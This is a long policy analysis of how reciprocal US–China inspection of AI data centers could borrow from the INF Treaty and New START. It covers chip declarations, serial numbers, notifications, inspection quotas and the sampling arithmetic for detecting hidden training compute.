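# Reciprocal US–China inspection of AI data centers on the model of the INF Treaty and New START

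## The two treaties and what an AI agreement would have to check

For much of the three decades after 1988, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's missile sites. The two states did not trust each other, and the visits let each check that the other kept to an arms control treaty. Several researchers have since proposed that the United States and China inspect each other's data centers in a similar way, to check that neither trains artificial intelligence (AI) models beyond an agreed limit. No such limit exists, and the two governments have so far agreed only to a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. If they did agree on a limit, whether inspection could work would depend on what the missile inspectors were able to check and how closely a data center resembles a missile base.

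The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the first of the two treaties, banned a whole class of weapon. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. Neither state could keep, produce or flight-test ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whatever warhead they carried. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *INF Treaty*, the parties had 18 months to destroy the missiles with ranges below 1,000 kilometers and three years to destroy the rest. The right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001, but the ban lasted until 2 August 2019, when the United States completed its withdrawal after accusing Russia of a violation.

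New START, which the United States and Russia signed on 8 April 2010, limited the number of weapons each side could have, whereas INF had banned the missiles it covered. Each side could deploy 1,550 strategic (long-range) nuclear warheads on no more than 700 missiles and heavy bombers, and could own 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years and was extended once, for five years. It expired on 5 February 2026, three years after Russia had suspended its participation. NTI's *New START Treaty* traces the treaty's verification measures back to START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons.

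### Declarations, inspections and satellites

Under all three treaties, verification began with a data exchange, in which each state gave the other a list of its treaty-limited weapons, with their types, numbers and locations. The places on the list were called declared sites. When a state moved or destroyed a missile, it sent a notification in a fixed format to keep the list current. Inspectors from the other state then travelled to a declared site and compared the list with what they found there. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes most of this work as simple measurement.

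Inspectors of this kind see only what the other side has listed. For everything else, the parties relied on national technical means, the treaties' term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. According to NTI, INF also barred each party from interfering with the other's sensors or using concealment that impeded them. A state that kept an extra missile therefore risked having an inspector count it at a declared site or a satellite photograph it anywhere else.

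Some other treaties between the same two states had no inspectors and relied entirely on satellites and, presumably, spies for verification. Baker finds no known major failure in the stronger system that INF, START I and New START shared, and reports that it detected the few known attempts at serious violation. But inspectors can hardly be credited with finding the missile over which Washington accused Moscow of breaking INF, because the dispute became public more than a decade after the treaty's inspections had ended.

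### What a training cluster is

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. The computer passes a batch of text or images through the model, measures how far the output is from the right one, calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error, and makes the change. A large training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times, with a new batch each time.

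No single processor could finish such a run in a useful amount of time, so developers divide it among AI chips, processors built to do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. The chips sit in racks, metal cabinets that also hold their power supplies and cooling. Fast links connect the chips within and between racks so that they can repeatedly pool their corrections to the weights during the run. These links make the chips a single training cluster rather than many separate computers. A large site needs a substantial power connection, and it needs a cooling plant because nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat.

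The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Four quantities determine it:

**total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds**

The peak is the rate a chip would reach if all its arithmetic circuits were always busy. Utilization is the share of that peak used for the training itself. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other. Baker and colleagues say developers commonly achieve about 50%.

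A cluster of 100,000 chips, with 72 chips to a rack, fills about 1,390 racks. If each chip has a peak of 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second and utilization is 40%, the cluster performs 100,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.4 = 10^20 FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes a million seconds, or about 12 days, and a run of 5×10^26 takes about 58 days. These inputs are assumptions, with a peak speed on the order of a recent data-center chip's.

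The power draw is a rougher estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts a site with 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, at about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so the cluster above matches some 250,000 of them and would draw 250 megawatts at the same efficiency. Newer chips do more work per watt, and a reasonable assumption of two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and everything else, gives 200 megawatts.

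Utilization is the term in the formula that inspectors would have the most trouble verifying. They can count chips, and a calendar gives the seconds. The peak rate follows from the chip's design, provided that the agreement fixes the number format, since many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. But inspectors can't see utilization by looking at a rack. If the inspected party declares 40% and reaches 50%, the cluster performs 6.25×10^26 FLOP over 58 days, while the declaration accounts for 5×10^26. The difference of 1.25×10^26 is enough for a secret run of 10^26.

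### What the rules might be

Most proposed limits cap the size of a single training run. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats such a cap as something the parties can raise in steps once they agree that the risk has fallen. Finke also points out that a cap does not stop progress, since better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations.

Proposals differ widely on where to set the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four would ban runs above a stated size. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the cap at 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would set it at 10^27, as would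 Aguirre. The choice greatly affects inspectors' work, as the illustrative chips show.

| Proposal | Cap on one run (FLOP) | Time for the 100,000-chip cluster to reach it | Chips that would reach it in 58 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | under 3 hours | 200 (3 racks) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 28 hours | 2,000 (28 racks) |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | 116 days | 200,000 (about 2,800 racks) |

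Only an enormous site could break a cap of 10^27 FLOP in a couple of months, but three racks in an office basement could break a cap of 10^24 in that time. The lower cap may well be safer if the inspecting party can enforce it, but a breach could happen in many more places.

Miotti and colleagues would also limit processing speed to 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre would limit it to 10^20. If the limit applies to peak speed, 10^19 allows 4,000 of the illustrative chips and 10^20 allows 40,000, so the 100,000-chip cluster would be illegal under either limit, even if it were never switched on. Of the proposed rules, this one is closest to New START because it limits equipment, which inspectors can count.

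A second kind of rule is a halt. Baker and colleagues' list of possible rules includes a ban on further development or large-scale deployment of a model while it poses unmanageable security risks. A general halt to large training runs would set the permitted number at zero, as INF did, but it would be harder to inspect unless it also shut the chips down. Under INF, a single banned missile seen after the destruction deadline proved a violation. The chips that train models also run finished ones for users, which is called inference, so an inspector who finds a data center running has learned very little about whether it is breaking the halt.

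The mildest rule would require states, or the companies in them, to report their largest models, the computation that went into each, and perhaps the results of safety tests. Scher and colleagues combine reporting with their ban, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Caps and halts also need declarations, because inspectors need something to compare their findings with.

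### Three things to verify

Whichever rule the parties chose, the inspecting party would have to establish three things:

1. The declared chips are where they should be.
2. The inspected party uses them as it has declared.
3. No other chips exist in numbers that matter.

Researchers divide the problem in slightly different ways but would check much the same things. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) name two violations, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. Scher and colleagues would locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and monitor their use. Baker and colleagues separate declared from undeclared computation, then divide the undeclared part between known and hidden sites.

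The missile treaties offer a lot of guidance on the first task, which involves lists, numbers and visits. They offer some on the third, which they handled with satellites, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of any regime to fail as the cap is lowered. They offer much less on the second, because an inspector who found a missile where the list placed it did not need to know how it had been used the week before.

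None of the three checks can make up for a failure in another. A perfect count of declared chips, for example, is of little use if the state has hidden a second cluster inside a mountain. As Baker and colleagues observe, a state that wants to cheat will look for the check it is most likely to pass, so the overall chance of catching it is roughly that of the weakest check.

Inspections would also have to detect violations quickly. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) formally models a pause during which the supply of computation keeps growing. A state that cheats late in the pause catches up with the frozen frontier sooner than one that cheats early, so the other side has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds for 18.9 months. That number depends on the example's assumptions,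 but it is hard to dispute that late cheaters would catch up faster if chip production continues.

### Who has proposed the missile treaties as a model

The idea of borrowing from INF and START turns up in several places:

- Baker draws lessons for AI from the whole nuclear record and concludes that, with enough preparation, verification would be no harder than problems which states have already managed.
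- Wasil and colleagues call New START's 18 structured inspections a year "a suggestive precedent" for data-center visits.
- Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, uses INF as a case study and imagines states inspecting each other's data centers, with the warning that the idea needs work before anyone can judge its feasibility.
- Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite START's inspection annex for joint monitoring of everything that passes through a data center's gates, and rate it highly feasible within two years.
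- MIRI's *Summary* of that work, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests in-person visits to count chips under an arrangement like START.
- Scher and colleagues, from the same institute, cite INF and START I among the precedents for their draft agreement.

Baker studies the treaties at length, while MIRI's summary mentions START only in parentheses. Koopmanschap and Barten, whose survey covers three of these works, state that their own analysis leaves out how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

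### A missile stays, a training run ends

The treaties' inspection methods are easier to adapt to a limit on computation than to a limit on a model's behavior, because chips and power use, like missiles, can be physically measured. Baker recommends a focus on hardware largely for this reason. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of inspectors using measurements to distinguish two outwardly identical Soviet missiles, only one of which INF banned, and correctly argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behavior in advance.

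The harder problem is that a training run lasts only days or weeks, while a missile lasts for years. A missile's owner has to store it, maintain it and sometimes move it, so an inspector who misses it in March may still find it in September. If the inspecting party used all 18 of New START's annual visits on a single data center and spaced them evenly, the visits would be about 20 days apart. The illustrative cluster finishes a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days, so a run could start and end between visits. On the next visit, the inspectors would find the same chips in the same racks, doing permitted work. To learn about the run, they would need a record of what the chips had done between visits.

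A training run produces a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Under INF, inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles, and a state caught with an illegal missile could in principle have corrected the violation by destroying it while inspectors watched. A state caught with an illegal model could delete it in front of witnesses but keep a copy. It could also publish the weights, and then no inspection of either state's data centers would bring the model back under control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds no direct nuclear parallel for the risk that a state publishes the weights.

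## Data exchanges, serial numbers and notifications

Inspections under both treaties started from a list. For INF, this was a Memorandum of Understanding that the two governments signed with the treaty in December 1987, describing their missiles as of 1 November. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reproduces it base by base. The entry for Postavy, a base for Soviet SS-20 mobile missiles in what is now Belarus, lists nine missiles, nine launchers, nine launch canisters, nine fixed shelters for launchers, and no transporter vehicles or training missiles. It gives the base's coordinates to the nearest second, and a diagram marked the boundary.

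Other parts of the memorandum covered factories, depots, repair plants, training sites and test ranges. A state with no facility of a given kind entered "none", a claim the other side could also prove false. A technical section gave the length, diameter and weight of each type of missile, with photographs, so that an inspector could identify a missile with a tape measure. In all, the United States declared 689 intermediate-range missiles and the Soviet Union 826.

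The New START database had similar fields for long-range weapons. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, it recorded the missiles, launchers and warheads at each base, and separated deployed missiles (those in a launcher) from the rest. A bomber could appear both at its home air base and at the repair plant or airfield where it was located. The two sides also listed which facilities were open to inspection and which were not. They listed submarines under overhaul at their home ports, partly because neither side could protect its sensitive equipment if inspectors visited a shipyard.

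### Why the declaration comes first

If inspectors had reached Postavy in the summer of 1988 without a list and counted ten SS-20s, they would have learned very little, because the Soviet Union still had three years to destroy its missiles and could legally own hundreds. With the list, a count of ten would have shown that the declaration was false. Inspectors could check the number of missiles at a site against the declared number without knowing how many the country had in total.

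INF reinforced the list by requiring every missile to be at a listed place or in transit between listed places, with transit limited to 25 days. A missile anywhere else was a violation, however few the state owned.

Under New START, each side had to hand over its data within 45 days of entry into force, and inspections could begin on day 60. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes START's inspections as a way to confirm what satellites and declarations had already indicated, although inspectors also picked up other useful information.

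A list is still only its owner's claim. Under the INF memorandum, each party was responsible only for the accuracy of its own data, and under New START, receiving the other party's list did not mean accepting it as accurate.

### Errors in the first INF lists

Both sides made errors in the first list and exchanged notes to correct them on 21 May 1988, eleven days before the treaty entered into force. The United States raised its count of missiles outside deployment areas from 260 to 266, which brought its total to 695. It also added eight Pershing IA missiles at an ammunition plant in Texas, where it had first listed none. It subtracted seven from the count at a depot in Colorado and one from the count in transit, so the Pershing IA total remained 170.

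The Soviet corrections changed the coordinates of two factories and moved an elimination site from Aralsk to Kapustin Yar, more than 1,000 kilometers away. The two sides had also agreed to reduce the listed length of the Soviet SS-23 missile's stage from 5.17 to 4.56 meters. This change affected what inspectors could search, because they had the right to look inside anything big enough to hold the stage.

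The United States itself reported the six extra missiles in May, so they were taken as a bookkeeping error. If inspectors had found them in July, they would have looked like evidence of cheating. An agreement on data centers would need a similar period for corrections, and probably a longer one. Six missiles were about 0.9% of the American total. The same error rate in a list of 100,000 chips would be about 870 chips, more than four times the number needed to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 58 days.

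### How serial numbers worked

The INF memorandum gave the number of missiles at each site but did not identify them individually. START added serial numbers, which the treaties call unique identifiers, for mobile intercontinental missiles. New START extended them to every long-range missile and heavy bomber and also included them in the relevant notifications, as the State Department (2010) explained at the signing.

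Each state applied the serial numbers itself, using any technology and size it liked, but could not change a number once it had declared it. The number normally went on the missile's first stage. A sealed canister hides the first stage, so the state had to repeat the number on the canister. When a missile was in its launcher, the state repeated the number on or near the launcher. Inspectors read the number from a spot their escorts chose. The tail number served as the serial number for American bombers.

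Serial numbers let inspectors catch a substitution that a count would miss. If a country declares nine missiles at a base and inspectors count nine, but one has a serial number listed at another base, the country has either failed to report a move or borrowed the missile to replace a missing one. The numbers also made it riskier to bring a hidden missile onto a declared base for maintenance, because an inspector might find it without a listed number.

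The weakness of serial numbers is that the owner supplies them. Critics of New START argued that the United States could not confirm that each Russian number was unique.

The Congressional Research Service reports the objection without endorsing it. Two missiles with the same serial number would pass any inspection that covered only one of them.

### Notifications

Both treaties required a full update every six months, and notifications kept the lists current in between. Under INF, a state reported a missile's transit within 48 hours of arrival and gave the missile's position for at least every fourth day of the journey. It announced the destruction of missiles 30 days ahead so the other side could send witnesses.

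Under New START, each side had five days to report almost any change in its data. The exception was warhead numbers, which were updated only every six months. Each side also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, so that the other side's satellites could watch for it. It had to announce missile launches beforehand and, if it held any major bomber exercises in a year, give 14 days' notice of one of them.

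The messages went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices the two governments set up in 1987 to exchange such messages. Each message followed a numbered format and had its own place in the year's sequence, so a missing message would leave a gap. Each side could use separate formats to ask about an unclear notification or to correct one. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a State Department release, reported 1,800 notifications in the treaty's first year, about five a day from the two sides combined.

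### A declaration for a training cluster

A data center could fill in a similar record. The sample below describes the illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips, and every entry is invented.

| Field | Sample entry | Closest field in the missile lists |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Site 12, with center coordinates and a diagram of the boundary, computer halls and storerooms | Base coordinates and site diagram |
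| Owner and operator | Company A owns the building; Company B owns and runs the chips | None |
| Chip model | Model X, with a peak of 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second at 16 bits, and photographs | Missile dimensions, weight and photographs |
| Chips installed | 100,000 in 1,389 racks | Missiles at the base |
| Rack (one of 1,389) | Hall 3, rack 417: 72 chips and their 72 serial numbers | Unique identifiers |
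| Other chips | 500 spares in store; 120 away at a repair plant | Non-deployed missiles; bombers away from base |
| Power capacity | 200 megawatts | None |
| External links | Four fiber routes, 1.6 terabits per second in total | None |
| Large tenants | None | None |
| Planned run | 5×10^26 FLOP on all installed chips at 40% utilization, 1 March to 28 April | Notice of a missile launch |

Inspectors could check most of these entries as they checked missile bases. The entry for a planned training run is different because it is a forecast. Its nearest precedent is the notice a state gave before launching a missile. Satellites can detect a launch, but nothing visible from outside a data center distinguishes one training run from another.

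A site's external network links matter because several sites can train one model together if enough data can pass between them. For the same reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than buildings. Such a registry would track each chip by serial number from the factory to its destruction, and a site's record would consist of the entries for the chips located there.

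The parties would also need a rule for what counts as a chip. New START counted a missile's first stage as the whole missile if a state stored that type in pieces. It also assumed that a canister that had left the factory with a missile inside still held one until the owner launched the missile or removed it for elimination. The equivalent rule for chips would count every processor from the day it leaves the factory until someone witnesses its destruction, whether or not the owner says it works.

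### Which events to report, and how fast

The notifications might look like this, with deadlines borrowed from the treaties where they fit:

| Event | Deadline | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leave a factory for a declared site | 48 hours before | New START factory notice |
| Chips arrive, or move to another site | 48 hours after | INF transit notice |
| Chips fail and the operator replaces them | One list per day | New START notice of changed data |
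| The owner scraps chips | 30 days before | INF destruction notice |
| The site gains power capacity or an external link | 30 days before | None |
| A large run starts | 48 hours before | Launch notice |
| A run grows beyond its declared size | Before it does | None |

New START's five-day notification rule would be too slow for a training run. In five days, the illustrative cluster performs 4.3×10^25 FLOP, over four times a cap of 10^25 FLOP, so the operator has to announce a large run in advance.

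### Repairs and replacements

A cluster's inventory would change much more often than a missile arsenal because chips fail all the time. If we assume that 5% of the cluster's chips fail in a year, the operator would remove about 14 a day and install 14 replacements. That makes about 10,000 changes a year at one site, compared with the 1,800 notifications that two nuclear powers exchanged about all their long-range weapons. A daily list in a fixed format would make the volume manageable, because software can compare serial numbers far faster than officials can.

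Cheating would be harder to deal with. An operator could report working chips as failures and take them elsewhere. At 14 chips a day, it would collect 200 in about two weeks, enough to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 58 days. Collecting 2,000, enough to break a cap of 10^25 FLOP in the same time, would take about five months. The whole cluster is too small to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP in 58 days, so under that cap the parties could tolerate rather sloppy records.

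Under New START, the owner of a bomber that had been cut up left the pieces in view of satellites for 60 days. Chips are too small for satellites to see, so the operator could instead keep failed chips in a sealed store until inspectors had checked their serial numbers and watched their destruction. Chips sent for repair would stay on the site's list, marked as away, like a bomber under repair, and the repair plant would also have to be a declared site.

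### Copied numbers and fake servers

Serial-number fraud has apparently already happened with AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works and check the labels for signs of tampering.

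A working chip can also identify itself electronically, using a secret key stored inside it. This is better than a sticker, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location.

Unlike missile inspectors, data center inspectors could sometimes check declared serial numbers against the manufacturer's records. An American company, for instance, could supply the serial numbers of chips it sold to a Chinese buyer. But makers often sell through server builders, distributors and resellers, and chips become harder to trace with each sale. US export filings also show cumulative shipments rather than what a site holds today. For chips that China designs and makes itself, the United States would have only the serial numbers China declared, just as it had only Russia's for missiles.

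### Cloud tenants

Many data centers rent out their chips, so a declaration that named only the chips' owners would reveal little about who might be training a model. An owner may not know what its customers are computing, but it knows how many chips each one rents and for how long, because it bills them.

The record could list every customer renting more than a threshold number of chips, which would depend on the cap. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, for instance, a customer using 2,000 of the illustrative chips would reach the limit in 58 days. A customer could stay below the threshold by renting from several providers under different names, so each government would have to combine the providers' reports and trace who owned the customers.

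Avellar and Grunewald consider having auditors check how much computing capacity a cloud provider has supplied to its customers. They rate the likely effectiveness of this as medium and class it as novel, meaning nobody uses it to verify export controls today. Checking a customer's stated purpose against its line of business is more established, but they rate its effectiveness as low. A state that set up a front company would presumably give it a plausible business.

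### What a site list gives to a military planner

A list of data centers would also give the other side a list of targets. The parties to the missile treaties accepted the same risk. INF gave the positions of missile bases to the nearest second, or about 30 meters, while New START gave those of missile silos only to the nearest minute, or nearly two kilometers. New START also kept coordinates, serial numbers and site diagrams from the public unless both sides agreed to release them, but the other side's military could still see them.

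Data centers are more exposed to attack than mobile missiles were, because they stay at their declared coordinates. A mobile missile could leave its base for the field, and New START did not limit where it went, so an attacker could not tell from the base's address where to find the missile in a war.

The address of a 200-megawatt site probably gives away little, since satellites can see the building, the substation and the cooling plant. The rest of the record is more sensitive. Someone planning an attack could learn from it which hall holds the chips and which cables connect the site to others, and a list of chip models would help anyone preparing a cyberattack. The parties could reduce the risk by limiting site diagrams to the boundary and the rooms that inspectors may enter, and by giving power capacity as a single figure without showing the equipment.

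A low cap makes the problem worse because, if three racks are enough for a violation, the list has to include small computer rooms that the other side may never have noticed, some of them perhaps in military buildings. New START's separate list of facilities closed to inspectors is a partial precedent, but a closed room full of AI chips would be an obvious place to cheat.

### What could start now

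The inventory part of the record needs no new technology. Avellar and Grunewald, who select only methods that could be in place in about a year, would have inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with rack-level inventories. US export controls offer a small precedent. Data Center Validated End Users, data centers approved in advance to receive controlled chips, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, the same interval as the treaties' full updates. Ordinary record-keeping rules for exports do not require such logs, but the Commerce Department's export control bureau could extend the rules to require them.

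The bureau has a small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald would give much of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors. That may be enough to police a company's exports, but a foreign government is unlikely to trust an auditor accredited by Washington to report what American data centers contain. Export controls also apply only to goods sent abroad. For a reciprocal agreement, the United States would have to require the same logs from data centers on its own territory and give them to China.

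## Short-notice inspections and annual quotas

Inspectors checked the lists mainly by visiting declared sites at short notice. The inspected party knew a team was coming, but learned which site the team had chosen only hours before taking the team there. Each treaty gave each party an annual quota of these visits.

### The kinds of inspection under INF

Apart from the resident inspectors at two factories, the INF Treaty had four kinds of inspection. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American agency that ran them, covers each kind over the treaty's first three years.

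Baseline inspections came first and checked the original declaration. From 1 July 1988, a month after entry into force, each side had 60 days to visit the other's declared sites. Harahan counts 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones, so the American teams had to average more than two a day. The treaty let each side run up to ten baseline inspections at once. One American team measured the six Soviet missile systems, and later teams used its figures as their standard.

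During elimination inspections, teams watched the other side destroy its missiles and launchers. When a state declared a site clear of everything the treaty covered, the other side sent a team for a closeout inspection. American teams carried out 133 of these and Soviet teams 31, because the United States had fewer sites to close.

Short-notice inspections under the INF Treaty covered all declared sites, active or closed, except former missile factories. Bases stayed open to inspection after they closed, so moving missiles back in was risky. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The quota fell because there was less left to inspect, and both sides had destroyed all their declared missiles by the end of May 1991. Under a cap on training runs, the quota would have no similar reason to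 fall, since the number of AI chips would probably keep growing.

### One INF visit, hour by hour

At least 16 hours before the team landed, its government sent a notification with the arrival time, the inspectors' names and the time the team would name its site. Escorts met the team at an agreed airport and examined its equipment. Between 4 and 24 hours after landing, the team leader gave the escorts the site's name and coordinates.

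The inspected party then had one hour to stop treaty missiles, launchers and support equipment from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Both sides set aside aircraft for this because they could not have met the nine-hour deadline without them.

At the site, the escorts told the team leader how many missiles, launchers and pieces of support equipment were present and provided a diagram showing their locations. The briefing took up to an hour and the inspection up to 24 hours. The two sides could agree to add eight hours, but in the first three years they never did.

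A team had at most ten members, who could split into groups of two or more. Some could watch the exits while the others searched. According to the treaty text published by the State Department, inspectors could look inside structures, containers and vehicles big enough to hold a treaty missile, but could examine smaller structures and containers only from the outside.

Within two hours of finishing an inspection, the team leader gave the escorts a factual report in English and Russian, which both sides signed. If the escorts could not explain an object or building, they photographed it for the report, and the governments could later raise it at a commission in Geneva.

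The airport where inspectors landed partly revealed which site they would inspect. A US team that landed in Moscow could name any of 72 bases and support sites in the western Soviet Union, while a Soviet team that landed at Dulles airport, near Washington, could choose from only five.

### Type One and Type Two inspections under New START

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten could be Type One inspections, at bases for long-range missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers. Eight could be Type Two inspections, at sites such as storage depots, repair plants, test ranges and formerly declared facilities.

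New START's timetable was more relaxed than INF's. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the parties allowed 24 hours for the journey so that teams could travel safely and would miss fewer deadlines because of bad weather.

| Step | INF short-notice inspection | New START inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before landing | At least 16 hours | At least 32 hours, sent in working hours |
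| Team names the site | 4 to 24 hours after landing | Within 4 hours of landing |
| Freeze on movements | Within 1 hour of naming | Within 1 hour of naming |
| Team reaches the site | Within 9 hours of naming | Within 24 hours of naming |
| Briefings | Up to 1 hour | Up to 1 hour |
| Inspection | Up to 24 hours | Usually up to 24 hours, plus the time needed to count warheads |
| Report | Within 2 hours of finishing | At a time the two sides agree |

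During the freeze, a missile base could not send out missiles, mobile launchers, or any container or closed vehicle big enough to hold one. It also could not open silo doors or start work on warheads. When the team arrived, the escorts handed over a written statement of how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the team leader then picked one missile to check. The base therefore committed to a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would check.

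The inspectors kept the open silo in view while the crew prepared the missile or removed its front section. The inspectors then counted the warheads, which were under covers that hid their design but not their number. If a silo that the base had declared empty held a missile, they could count its warheads too.

Escorts also had to tell the inspectors at the airport how many of the base's missiles were currently at the base. If fewer than half of its deployed land-based missiles were present, the team could choose another site or go home without using up an inspection. A data center agreement could use a similar rule for chips that an operator lists as away for repair.

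### How many inspections the parties used

In the INF Treaty's first three years, each side used its full quota of 60 short-notice inspections. Over all 13 years of inspections, the United States carried out 851 inspections of all kinds, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

Each side also used all 18 of its New START inspections in the treaty's first year, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By 18 October 2012, with less than four months of the second year left, the United States had made 14 inspections and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* (2012).

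The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. Inspections had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. During that time, satellites could still look for Russia's missiles. If an AI agreement relied only on visits, three years without inspectors would leave time for dozens of unchecked training runs.

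### Why supporters said 18 inspections equalled 28

New START allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, which the Congressional Research Service considers essentially equivalent to the 28 allowed under START I. Under START I, inspectors checked a base's data and counted the warheads on a missile in separate visits. A Type One inspection under New START did both. The ten Type One inspections were therefore equivalent to 20 START I inspections, and the eight Type Two inspections brought the total to 28.

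Supporters also pointed out that there were fewer sites to inspect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) reports 35 Russian sites under New START, compared with 70 in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan under START I. It quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility, per year".

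Mullen's claim holds only if each Type One inspection counts as two. New START then had 28 inspections for 35 sites, or 0.8 per site, double START I's 0.4. It had 18 actual visits, or 0.51 per site, about 29% more than START I. A combined visit may collect as much information as two separate ones, but it can surprise the other side only once. For data centers, where the inspected party could change what its chips are doing within minutes, the number of separate visits matters more.

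Critics also objected that ten missiles a year were too few to reveal how many warheads Russia had deployed. Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists replied, in a passage the Center quotes, that the inspectors only had to test Russia's declaration. Suppose Russia put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and lied about them. One random check would catch the lie only 10% of the time, but ten checks would catch it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). If Russia cheated on 20% of its missiles, ten checks would catch it about 90% of the time.

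Oelrich's reply is convincing for missiles, and the same logic applies to any list that inspectors can sample. It depends on any mismatch between the list and what is on site still being there when inspectors arrive.

### The chance that inspectors visit a given site

Suppose a country declares 35 data centers, as many sites as Russia had, and the inspecting party visits 18 different ones each year, chosen at random. The chance that any one site gets a visit in a given year is 18/35, or 51%. The chance that it goes two years without one is (17/35)^2, or 24%.

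A state that cheats at several sites takes a bigger risk. If it has falsified the records of two sites, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them within a year is 77%. With three sites it is 90%.

These odds are worse if the cap is low. If a country had to declare 1,000 small computer rooms, the New START quota of 18 visits a year would give each room a 1.8% yearly chance of inspection, making the quota little more than symbolic.

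If the agreement copies New START's two types of inspection, the 51% also overstates the risk at some sites and understates it at others. With ten visits to large training clusters and eight to warehouses and repair plants, each group's odds would depend on how many sites it contained.

### How many racks inspectors would have to open

Inside a data center, the team could walk through the halls and count every rack. It could not check every chip in a cluster of 100,000 within a day, so it would have to sample. The escorts would first hand over a list of the declared contents of each rack, as New START escorts handed over warhead numbers, and the team would then pick racks at random. Inspectors would open each selected rack, count the chips, and compare their model and serial numbers with the list.

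Call a rack false if its contents do not match the list, because chips are missing, for example, or because non-working replicas have taken their place. If a site has N racks, of which k are false, and inspectors open n of them, the chance of finding at least one false rack is:

**P = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)**

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n racks out of N. C(N−k, n) is the number of those choices that contain no false rack, so the fraction is the chance of missing every false rack. In a room with ten racks, two of them false, there are 120 ways to choose three racks, and 56 of them miss both false ones. The chance of detection is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

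The illustrative cluster has 1,389 racks. The table gives the number of racks that inspectors would have to open for a 95% chance of finding at least one false rack.

| False racks | Share of the cluster | Racks to open | Serial numbers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5% | 57 | 4,104 |
| 28 | 2% | 140 | 10,080 |
| 14 | 1% | 267 | 19,224 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 877 | 63,144 |

The total number of racks at a site has little effect on detection when the sample is small. Even at a site of unlimited size, inspectors would need to check only 59 racks to detect fraud if 5% of the racks were false. The number of false racks has a large effect, because a state that needs only a few chips can hide them among many honest entries.

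In 58 days at a hidden site, the 28 racks in the second row could break a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and the three racks in the last row could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would have to open almost two-thirds of the cluster to catch the theft of three racks.

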